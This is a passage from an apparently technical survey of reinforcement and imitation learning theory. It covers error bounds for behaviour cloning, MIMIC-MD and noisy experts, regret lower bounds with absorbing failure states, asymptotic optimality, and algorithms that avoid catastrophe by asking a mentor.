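A learner that knows the transition probabilities can plan around gaps in the demonstrations. That is enough to avoid failure in the task with rare states, but in general more than one action may look reasonable, and the learner does not know the rewards. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues introduced in 2020, chooses between such actions as follows:

1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves.
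2. In every state and step that the first half covers, copy the expert.
3. Use the second half to estimate how often the expert passes through a gap in the first half and then reaches each state and action.
4. Fill the gaps with actions that make the learner's own frequencies match these estimates as closely as possible. The learner can calculate its own frequencies because it knows the transitions.

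For a deterministic expert, the average regret is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman and colleagues explain the exponent in their 2021 paper. The probability of having met a gap by step t is at most of order |S|t/N. The learner has to estimate frequencies only for these episodes, and with N demonstrations the total error is at most of order

√(|S|/N) × √(|S|t/N) = |S|√t/N.

Summing over t = 1 to H gives the bound, which is smaller than cloning's by a factor of √H (10 at H = 100). A second bound, H√(|S|/N), is linear in the horizon but falls more slowly as N increases.

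The 2021 paper also shows that MIMIC-MD's policy can be computed in polynomial time, and that no algorithm can improve on H^(3/2)/N in general when there are three or more states. With two states, MIMIC-MD achieves nearly linear growth. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists replay estimation as a later optimal method. Replay estimation reduces the variance in estimates of how often the expert visits each state.

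The 2021 lower bound also relies on absorbing states. The agent reaches a junction with probability about 1/N per step. From there, a red action leads permanently to one state and a blue action to another, and only one of them gives a reward. The expert's choice at the junction can differ at every step, and a constant fraction of these choices never appear in the demonstrations. If these unseen choices are like coin tosses, the number of red ones is uncertain by about √H. Since the agent is at the junction with probability about 1/N at each step, the uncertainty in its final position is about √H/N. Adding up the rewards over the episode gives H^(3/2)/N.

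This example becomes much easier if the learner knows that the expert is optimal, because a single observed choice shows which state is better. Rajaraman and colleagues obtain a loss of order H log(NH)/N in this case. They leave open whether near-linear growth is possible for every problem with known transitions and an optimal expert.

A learner that does not know the transitions can sometimes estimate them by practising without the expert. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives lower bounds for this setting. When demonstrations are scarce, the amount of practice required depends on the number of transition models the learner has to consider. This practice is itself risky if the agent can enter a failure state it cannot leave.

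### Continuous actions

All these bounds measure error by whether an action is right or wrong. This suits pressing a button but not turning a steering wheel, where the learner will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate a smooth policy to within about 1/N and still have an error rate of 1 by this measure. The bound εH² then exceeds H and is useless. The log-loss guarantee fails for the same reason.

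A small error in the angle may still be harmless if its effects fade. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore study systems in which the effects of any disturbance fade exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Even there, they construct problems in which the learner's error on the expert's states can be small but its error when it acts alone is at least of order

1.05ᴴ × (the error on the expert's states),

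up to a fixed limit. This applies to every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that depends on the current state alone, with any added noise independent of the state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well may therefore amplify small deviations. For example, if its steering multiplies any sideways deviation by 1.05 per step, a 1 mm deviation grows to 13 cm after 100 steps and 17 m after 200.

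Here the expert could correct the deviation if it took over, so there is no absorbing failure. The cost per step is at most 1, so the total cannot exceed H. The ratio of the error when the policy runs to the error during training grows exponentially. This growth may be less serious for short episodes, since 1.05ᴴ is smaller than H² until H is about 220.

Several changes avoid this result. The learner can commit to several actions at a time without looking at the state in between (action chunking), or use a diffusion policy, which can represent more complicated random choices. In a simulation of the hard system, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing 4 or 8 actions at a time improved them further. Doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy, since the system is stable by itself. Demonstrations also suffice if they cover enough variation around the expert's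 usual path, because they show how the expert corrects small deviations. A learner that knows the dynamics can also restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable without control, and the learner has only ordinary demonstrations and no knowledge of the dynamics, no algorithm or policy class avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

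Many robot learners divide continuous actions into a finite number of bins. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the error of log-loss cloning then grows only polynomially in H if the dynamics are stable and the probability of each bin changes gradually with the state. Errors can still grow exponentially under the weaker condition that similar states lead to similar actions.

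Walker2d also has continuous actions, and its rescaled regret did not increase between 50 and 500 steps. The exponential result is a worst case, and a real task may not resemble it.

### Noisy experts

The expert's own mistakes can also cause exponential growth. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that, on each step, an action drawn from a noise distribution replaces the expert's intended action with probability η. The learner sees only the noisy expert but has to perform as well as the expert would without noise.

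Suppose any noisy action leads to an absorbing failure. A demonstration then shows what the expert does late in the episode only if no earlier action was noisy, and the probability of H steps without a noisy action is (1 − η)ᴴ. With η = 0.05, that is 1 in 169 demonstrations at H = 100 and 1 in 28,500 at H = 200. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow at this exponential rate in the worst case, even if the expert is deterministic apart from the noise and the learner knows the noise distribution. The effect is negligible when η is much smaller than 1/H. With η = 0.001 and H = 100, about 90% of demonstrations contain no noisy action.

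The learner can avoid this by controlling the agent itself and asking the noisy expert what to do in each state. The expert may still give a wrong answer, but the agent no longer acts on it, so one error does not spoil the rest of the episode. If the learner fails, later answers are useless, as with DAgger. But the learner's error rate falls as it learns, while the expert's stays the same.

For a deterministic expert with unknown noise, Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

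R log|Π| / [N(1 − η(1 + ρ))²],

where ρ is the largest probability that the noise distribution gives to any one action. The quantity 1 − η(1 + ρ) must be positive. It is the smallest possible gap between the probability of the right answer, which is at least 1 − η, and that of any wrong answer, which is at most ηρ. With η = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1 the gap is 0.78, and the noise multiplies the bound by about 1.6 at any horizon. When the expert chooses at random, the guarantee requires the learner to know the noise, and the number of practice episodes can grow polynomially with H.

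On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model evaluates each token (a word or part of a word) given what the student has written so far. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, including everything that followed the teacher's errors. Standard on-policy distillation samples the student's tokens at random, which adds errors. NAIL, a variant by Sriraman and colleagues, makes the student always write its most probable next token during training, as it will in use.

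The test task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with written intermediate steps. The noisy teacher made an error with probability 0.2 per token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens, much like an agent in an absorbing failure state, so only about 1 in 1,000 of its answers would stay correct for 31 tokens. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. With a teacher without noise, most methods worked, and fine-tuning learned fastest.

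Another experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at its normal level of randomness and none at a much higher level. When the teacher was at the higher level, only one of the two versions of NAIL learned to solve any problems. At the normal level, all the on-policy methods clearly outperformed fine-tuning. The teacher's randomness may not explain this second result, because the smaller student may be unable to copy its teacher exactly, in which case the linear bound for cloning would not apply.

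### Growth under different assumptions

The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so R = H and no loss can exceed H. It leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. In the rows with log|Π|, the policy class does not grow with the horizon.

| Setting | Main assumption | Bound on loss | Growth with H for fixed N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, separate policy for each step | Deterministic expert | \|S\|H²/N | Quadratic |
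| DAgger, separate policy for each step | A wrong action costs at most μ | μ\|S\|H/N | Linear if μ is constant, quadratic if μ = H |
| Log-loss cloning, shared policy | Π contains the deterministic expert | H log\|Π\|/N | Linear |
| Log-loss cloning, shared policy | Π contains the random expert | H√(log\|Π\|/N) | Linear, but a fixed loss needs N to grow with H² |
| MIMIC-MD | Known transitions, deterministic expert | \|S\|H^(3/2)/N | H^(3/2) |
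| Continuous actions, simple smooth policy | Stable but unknown dynamics | At least 1.05ᴴ × training error, up to a limit | Exponential in the worst case |
| Noisy expert, demonstrations only | Known noise, expert otherwise deterministic | H(1 − η)^(−H) log\|Π\|/N | Exponential |
| Noisy expert, questioned on the learner's path | Right answer remains the most likely one | H log\|Π\|/[N(1 − η(1 + ρ))²] | Linear |

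## Trial-and-error learning with and without restarts

A learner with no expert to copy or question can find out which actions are fatal only by taking them. How much it loses this way depends mainly on whether it can start again. Suppose it knows that one of the two actions in Kosoy's problem leads to s₂, but not which one, so it picks at random. If it restarts in s₁ every 100 steps, it loses 50 steps on average in the first episode and none afterwards, because either outcome reveals the safe action. In a single run of 100,000 steps, it loses 50,000 steps on average.

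### Failures that cost one episode

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies problems with many forbidden actions that the learner doesn't know in advance. Any forbidden action leads to an absorbing "cemetery" state with no reward, so the learner then knows for certain that the action was forbidden. In the paper's hardest example, only one action is allowed on the first step. With ten actions and episodes of H = 100 steps, a learner tries 4.5 forbidden actions on average before it finds the allowed one. It therefore loses an average of 450 steps, whether it runs for a hundred episodes or a million.

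More generally, let d be the number of independent unknowns in the rule that separates allowed from forbidden actions, which is at most |S||A|. A learner that never repeats an action it could know is forbidden fails at most d times, so its regret is at most dH. Reboul and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every learner's regret is at least (H/4)(d − 1) once it has run for d − 1 episodes.

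A learner can sometimes lose less reward on its experiments by running them late. In a second example, some of the wrong first actions lead to a detour that gives a reward of 1 per step, and on the last step of the detour the learner can try the same set of actions. A wrong guess there loses about 2 steps of reward instead of 100. But a learner that assumes the best about every untried action never uses the detour, since an untried first action might earn the full H and the detour earns at most H − 1. A learner that plans its experiments can take the detour, and its regret then depends on the sum of H and d instead of their product.

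### The standard lower bound

Outcomes are often random, and then a single failure reveals very little. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, built the standard hard problem of this kind from a good and a bad absorbing state. An episode goes as follows:

1. The agent starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to about a third of the episode.
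2. When it leaves, it moves through a branching tree of states to one of the leaves, choosing a branch at each step.
3. At the leaf, it takes an action that leads to the good state or the bad state, each with probability 1/2.
4. The good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays 0. Payment begins only after the latest possible departure, so the agent loses nothing by waiting.

The exception is one combination of step, leaf and action that leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + ε, and the learner has to find it.

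The number of combinations, M, is of order H|S||A|, because the right moment could be any of about H/3 steps. Telling a probability of 1/2 + ε from 1/2 takes about 1/ε² tries, just as it takes many tosses to detect a slightly biased coin. In K episodes, the learner can try each combination about K/M times, so it cannot reliably detect an ε of about √(M/K). As long as it misses the right combination, it loses ε times the steps that remain, which is of order εH per episode. Over K episodes the regret is therefore of order

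K × H × √(H|S||A|/K) = √(H³|S||A|K).

Two of the three powers of H under the root come from the absorbing states, because the agent collects the result of one choice on most of the remaining steps. If the good state gave reward for only one step, the bound would be √(H|S||A|K). *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses the same method for learners with several objectives. A single random outcome determines the reward on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, which multiplies the regret by H − 1. The third power arises because the agent has to find the right step. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, this power disappears and the bound is H√(|S||A|K).

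The formal theorem gives, for every algorithm, a problem in which its expected regret is at least

√(H³|S||A|K)/(48√6).

Regret here compares the learner with the optimal policy started afresh in each episode. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, transitions that may differ from step to step, at least six states and two actions, and at least H|S||A| episodes. It also assumes the states form a complete tree with depth at most H/3, a third of the episode length. An appendix relaxes the completeness condition. If the tree has to be deeper than H/3, the bound becomes exponential in H.

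Suppose there are two actions, six states (two of them leaves) and a horizon of 100, with 33 possible moments to leave. The learner then has 132 combinations to choose from. For 10,000 episodes, the proof sets ε to about 0.04, so the right combination succeeds 54% of the time. A learner that never finds it loses about 2.6 steps per episode. The proof guarantees that, in at least one version of the problem, every learner loses at least half of that, about 13,100 steps in total. (The theorem's simpler formula gives 2,900.)

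The same rate can arise without permanent failures, because a bad state that lasts for much of the episode is enough. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) had earlier sketched this in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, using a good and a bad state, each of which the agent leaves with a probability of about 1/H per step. They write the bound as H√(|S||A|T), which looks different only because their T counts steps instead of episodes, so T = HK.

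### Algorithms that match it

Most algorithms with guarantees of this kind are optimistic, meaning that they treat an action as leading somewhere good until the evidence rules it out. Jin and colleagues analyse a version of Q-learning that stores an estimated value for every state, action and step. All the estimates start at H, the largest total reward possible in an episode, so each action has the maximum estimated value until the learner tries it. A bonus that shrinks with the number of tries keeps the estimates high for rarely tried actions.

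UCBVI, from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, was the first algorithm to match the lower bound, though only after a very large number of episodes. Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2021) matched it with UCBMQ, a form of Q-learning, in *UCB Momentum Q-learning*. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then matched it for any number of episodes with a modified version of the MVP algorithm, in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and its last column uses the example with six states, two actions and H = 100.

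| Algorithm | Regret bound | Episodes before it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Jin and colleagues) | √(H⁴\|S\|\|A\|K) plus smaller terms | Never; too high by √H = 10 |
| UCBVI | √(H³\|S\|\|A\|K) + H³\|S\|²\|A\| | About 430 million |
| UCBMQ | √(H³\|S\|\|A\|K) + H⁴\|S\|\|A\| | About 120 billion |
| Modified MVP | √(H³\|S\|\|A\|K), or HK if smaller | 1 |

Domingues and colleagues say the Q-learning algorithm in the first row matches their bound, but Ménard and colleagues, like the paper that introduced the algorithm, put it a factor of √H above that bound.

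*Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) extends the match, up to logarithmic factors, to problems in which an adversary sets the losses. MVP builds an explicit model of the transitions, so it needs more memory than Q-learning. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that it is still an open question whether methods without such a model can be optimal for every number of episodes and keep their memory advantage.

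### Low regret with many failures

A learner can match the lower bound on regret and still fail often. In the example with 10,000 episodes, even the optimal policy ends up in the bad state 46% of the time, or about 4,600 times. Those failures don't count as regret, because regret is measured relative to the optimal policy.

Sublinear regret allows an unlimited number of failures even when the optimal policy never fails. Suppose a learner wrecks its drone on the first step of √K of K episodes. With episodes of H = 100 steps, it wrecks 100 drones in 10,000 episodes, for an average loss of 1 step per episode. After a million episodes it has wrecked 1,000 drones, but its average loss has fallen to 0.1 steps per episode.

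Some of these losses are unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues show that when a problem has almost no randomness, their algorithm's regret falls to order |S||A|H², and that no algorithm can remove this term in general. A learner would lose this much if it tried every action once in every state at every step and lost one episode on each try. In the example, that comes to 1,200 episodes. A simulator can run that many in a few minutes, but few people would accept losing them with real drones.

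### Two environments that no learner can tell apart

Now the learner has a single run of T steps with no restarts. In environment 1, action a is safe and b is fatal, as in Kosoy's problem. Environment 2 is identical except that a is fatal and b is safe. Before its first action, the learner has seen nothing that differs between the two, so it chooses action a with the same probability, p, in both.

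- In environment 1, it takes b with probability 1 − p and loses all T steps. Its expected regret is at least (1 − p)T.
- In environment 2, it takes a with probability p and loses all T steps. Its expected regret is at least pT.

The two regrets add up to at least T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. With T = 1,000 and p = 0.9, the learner loses at least 100 steps in environment 1 and 900 in environment 2. Tossing a fair coin minimizes the worst-case regret. If the learner survives, it knows which action is safe and loses nothing more, so its regret is exactly T/2 in both environments.

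This proof places no limit on the learner's memory, computing power or cleverness, because the learner can enter the failure state before any of these can help. Having more actions to choose from can increase the worst-case regret. If only one of ten actions is safe, and it could be any of them, every learner has a regret of at least 0.9T in at least one of the ten possible environments.

Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" is the same problem. The argument appears earlier in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where the same first output leads to heaven in one environment and to hell in the other.

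Caution prevents the failure but doesn't reduce the regret. Suppose the learner has a third action, "wait", that always gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the state unchanged. A learner that waits forever is never trapped, but it gets 0.5 less reward per step than the best policy in either environment, so its regret is again T/2. Plaut and colleagues write that an agent can neither neglect an unexplored action, since it might lead to paradise, nor risk it, since it might lead to disaster.

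### Assumptions that remove the problem

A learner can find out which environment it is in from a mentor or from advance knowledge of safe behaviour. Most theoretical work assumes the learner has neither, and instead changes the environment or the definition of regret.

An environment is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Its diameter, D, is the average number of steps in the longest such trip when the agent takes the quickest route. In a communicating version of the two-environment problem, s₂ has a way back to s₁. If the return takes 20 steps on average, the coin toss loses the agent about 10 steps on average, however long the run is. Restarts have much the same effect. Domingues and colleagues point out that if the agent returns to its starting state after every H steps, the average trip between any two states it can reach within an episode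 takes at most 2H steps.

For single runs, Jaksch and colleagues (2010) give a lower bound on regret of order √(D|S||A|T). When D is as large as T/(|S||A|), the bound is of order T, so the regret is linear again. As with slow repairs, a way back helps only if it takes little time compared with the length of the run.

The assumption leaves out every failure that is really permanent, and a learner cannot check it in advance without trying the actions in question. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, compare it with the common assumption that noise follows a normal distribution. An algorithm that makes that mistake often does only slightly worse on real noise. One that wrongly assumes it can always recover may fail catastrophically, because such failures are precisely what it disregards. (They call these environments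 ergodic, a word that other authors reserve for stricter conditions.)

The other approach counts regret only from the state the learner has reached, so regret stops growing once the learner is stuck in s₂. Such guarantees need neither restarts nor a way back to earlier states. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* reports an optimal regret rate, up to logarithmic factors, of √(|S||A|T/(1 − γ)³) over T steps, which is sublinear in T.

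### Agents that explore forever

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to eventually act optimally from wherever it is, which is a weaker requirement than sublinear regret. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that an agent can meet a weak version of it by deliberately entering a trap. Cohen and colleagues prove that the requirement also pushes agents towards destruction they don't intend.

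In their setting, the environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer can calculate. It never restarts and need not be Markov. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its discounted reward, scaled so that earning the maximum reward forever has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value from the same history shrinks to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these gaps over time shrinks to 0.

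The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the long run. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause or undergo the event, or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, of fixed length, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls "incapacitated". The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it covers only situations that recur with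 a positive long-run frequency.

The proof has two parts:

1. The agent has to try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action only five times and then never again. There is another environment that has behaved identically so far but would pay the maximum reward forever after a sixth try. The agent cannot tell the two apart, and by the No Heaven assumption its present value stays below 1. In the other environment it would therefore fall short of the best possible value forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. It must keep trying.
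2. Trying everything is eventually fatal. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0. With ε = 0.001, that is 37% after 1,000 tries and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

The first part repeats the two-environment argument, except that here the unknown heaven forces the agent to act. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be constantly missing out.

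The theorem sets no time limit on the agent's destruction, so an agent that explores rarely enough might survive for longer than the result matters to anyone. Incapacitation, the alternative outcome, can also be milder than the word suggests, since it includes the case where an agent's owners fence off the cliff. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word would not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but argue that a person or an autopilot unable to do so has lost a great deal of capacity. The result also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible. An engineer who can rule out most of them beforehand, including those where a sixth jump off the roof brings a huge reward, need not build an agent that keeps jumping.

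An agent can also give up on asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. The agent's prior probability that the step never comes is 1/2, and its discount factor is 0.9. The second action is worth trying at the start. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the change never comes is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. The agent therefore stops trying, and may miss the better reward forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given their theorem.

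### Averages over many runs and the outcome of one

Expected regret is an average over all the ways a run could go. With restarts, the learner has many runs and good ones can make up for bad ones, but without restarts it has only one. The coin-tossing learner in the two-environment problem earns about 1/2 per step on average, but it earns 1 on every step in half of its possible runs and nothing in the other half.

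Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over many runs at any given step equals the long-run average within a single run, with probability 1. Their non-ergodic example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

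Baumann and colleagues conclude that expected reward is a poor objective for a single agent that has to keep working. In this example, though, the problem is averaging over single trips, which assumes that the robot is intact at the start of each one. A robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, so its expected total cannot exceed 8,910 points. The safe route earns 80 points per trip for as long as the robot runs, and its expected total is higher for runs of 23 trips or more. Expected reward favours the safe route on runs of that length if it is calculated over the whole run and the model includes the absorbing state.

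Ergodicity does not make a robot safe. Baumann and colleagues define a weaker, asymptotic version, which only requires the average reward over time and the average across runs to agree in the limit. A robot that always takes the direct route satisfies it, because both averages tend to 0. A learner that chooses by coin toss fails even this weaker condition when there is one good and one bad absorbing state, as in Heaven or Hell.

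In another of their examples, the expected total is misleading. A player starts with 100 units and stakes everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, so staking everything maximises it. But one head and one tail multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 13,150, but median wealth is 0.52. Baumann and colleagues report that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found less ruinous policies than staking everything, but its players still lost money.

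## Asking a mentor before a dangerous action

Without a mentor, a learner in the two-environment problem can only guess which of the two actions is fatal in a single run of T steps. If the learner asks a mentor once, before its first action, and the mentor takes action a, the learner knows that a is safe and can repeat it for the rest of the run.

Larger problems have many states, and a learner that asked in all of them would never work alone. The usual protocol therefore gives it a choice on every step: it observes the state, then either picks an action itself or asks and lets the mentor decide. Two quantities measure its success, its regret and the number of questions, and both should grow more slowly than the length of the run. (DAgger also questions an expert, but to collect training data, not to avert a failure on the current step.)

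### A mentor who never enters a trap

Apart from safety, Kosoy asks very little of the mentor. It has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
- With a probability of more than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for an agent planning far enough ahead.

Kosoy calls such a mentor "ε-sane", but it can still perform poorly. In the version of the two-environment problem with the harmless action "wait", which earns 0.5, a mentor who waits 90% of the time and takes the best action 10% of the time meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1, yet earns only 0.55 per step on average. An agent that always asked would earn no more than that, so an agent must do better than its mentor to have low regret relative to the best possible policy.

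The algorithm starts with N hypotheses, each of which specifies both the transition probabilities and how the mentor behaves. They are equally likely at first. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of m steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and plan the best policy for it.
2. On each step, check the planned action against every surviving hypothesis. If the mentor might take that action under all of them, take it. Otherwise, delegate the step to the mentor.
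3. Update the probabilities of the hypotheses using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η. If this removes the hypothesis behind the current plan, take only actions that pass the check, and delegate when there are none, until the interval ends.

The check works because a sane mentor never takes a fatal action. If the true hypothesis is among the remaining hypotheses and assigns a nonzero probability to the mentor taking the planned action, the action is safe, even if the agent has never seen the mentor take it.

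In the example with "wait", the agent might draw the hypothesis that a is best. Under the other hypothesis the mentor never takes a, so the agent delegates. It learns nothing while the mentor waits. Once the mentor takes a or b, that rules out one hypothesis and the agent can act alone. The agent asks ten times on average and loses about 4.5 steps' worth of reward, whereas the mentor would lose 0.45 on every step.

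In general, the agent delegates a planned action only when the surviving hypotheses disagree about whether the mentor would ever take it. Hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η give the mentor a chance above ε of taking the action, and others with a combined probability of at least η rule it out. The agent therefore gains information of order ηε on average each time it delegates. The initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε).

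A smaller η leads to more questions, but a larger one makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis, after which nothing protects it from a fatal action. With discounting, and with regret scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kosoy's bound on the average regret over the N hypotheses is of order

ηN + t/m + √(αm ln N/η) + (αm ln N/η²)(1/ε + |A|),

where α = 1 − γ and t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The terms cover the loss of the true hypothesis, the effects of non-fatal mistakes on later intervals, plans based on wrong hypotheses, and delegation. Setting η in proportion to α^(1/4) and m in proportion to α^(−1/4) makes all four of order α^(1/4). In ordinary units of reward, the regret relative to the optimal policy from the same start is then of order α^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4).

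Ignoring constants, an effective horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 steps and 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of 1 million steps and 100 delegations, so the share of reward lost falls from 10% to 1%. The limit on delegations can fail with a probability of order α^(1/4), because the agent may discard the true hypothesis.

However, the regret bound has large constants, including a factor of N^(3/2), ignoring logarithms. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is below the trivial limit of 1 only for effective horizons above about 28 million steps, even with t = 0 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1. The method also needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the designer has to choose η and m in advance for a particular discount factor.

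### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider only survival, not ordinary reward. The payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's on the same sequence of inputs.

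An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the agent's regret is 0.63, although its average loss per step is 0.001. The usual goal of sublinear regret is therefore too weak. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach 0 as the number of steps T grows, so an agent with more steps ahead has to take smaller risks on each one.

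The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice one sees whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some reason to think that an answer applies elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. Suppose the mentor recommended an action for input x′, and the agent now faces x. Taking the old recommendation instead of asking again can change the payoff by at most

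L × (the distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. An answer about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly as good for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

This assumption is not enough by itself. In their counterexample, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and which one is safe varies independently between sections. The other action carries a slight risk, which rises from 0 at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. The agent therefore can't use the mentor's answer in one section to infer which action is safe in the next.

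Suppose L = 1, T is a million, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. If there are 10,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 90% of them, and it picks the risky action in about half of those. Each risky choice has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that an agent that guessed every time would still have about an 88% chance of surviving. But whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the number of sections, f, can be chosen to grow faster than the number of questions and more slowly than T. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret then approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

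The mentor in this example can switch between actions arbitrarily often. The positive result excludes such mentors by requiring a policy class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. One way to meet this requirement starts with a class of finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of distance makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in places an adversary picks. If an adversary can pick every input exactly, the class instead needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes a good learner makes when it sees the right answer after every guess.

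The algorithm asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update weights on the candidate policies, which limits how often it disagrees with the mentor. It also asks before taking an action if none of its stored answers recommend that action for a close enough input, which limits the damage from each disagreement. Over T steps with n-dimensional inputs, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1 and a million steps, these are about 0.01 and 100,000, leaving out constants.

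### From survival to reward

A surgical robot that refuses to operate avoids surgical errors but is no use to anyone. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to ordinary reward in problems with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret now compares the agent with the mentor, each running separately from the same starting state. They build the algorithm in three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one:

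1. Take an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor when it sees every answer. Let it ask on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random, and learn from those. It then makes about T/k times as many mistakes as it would have made in a run of k steps.
2. Follow this algorithm in familiar states and ask in unfamiliar ones. A state is familiar if it lies within a distance r of one where the mentor, asked for the same reason, recommended the action the agent is about to take. Each remaining mistake then changes the chance of catastrophe by at most Lr.
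3. Use the same algorithm, unchanged, to earn reward. If its total regret for catastrophe approaches 0, its regret for reward grows more slowly than T.

The third reduction is less obvious, because avoiding catastrophe in one problem does not ensure a high reward there. But the agent's behaviour depends only on states and the mentor's answers, not on observed payoffs, so the guarantee from the second reduction holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of reaching particular states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these must visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor.

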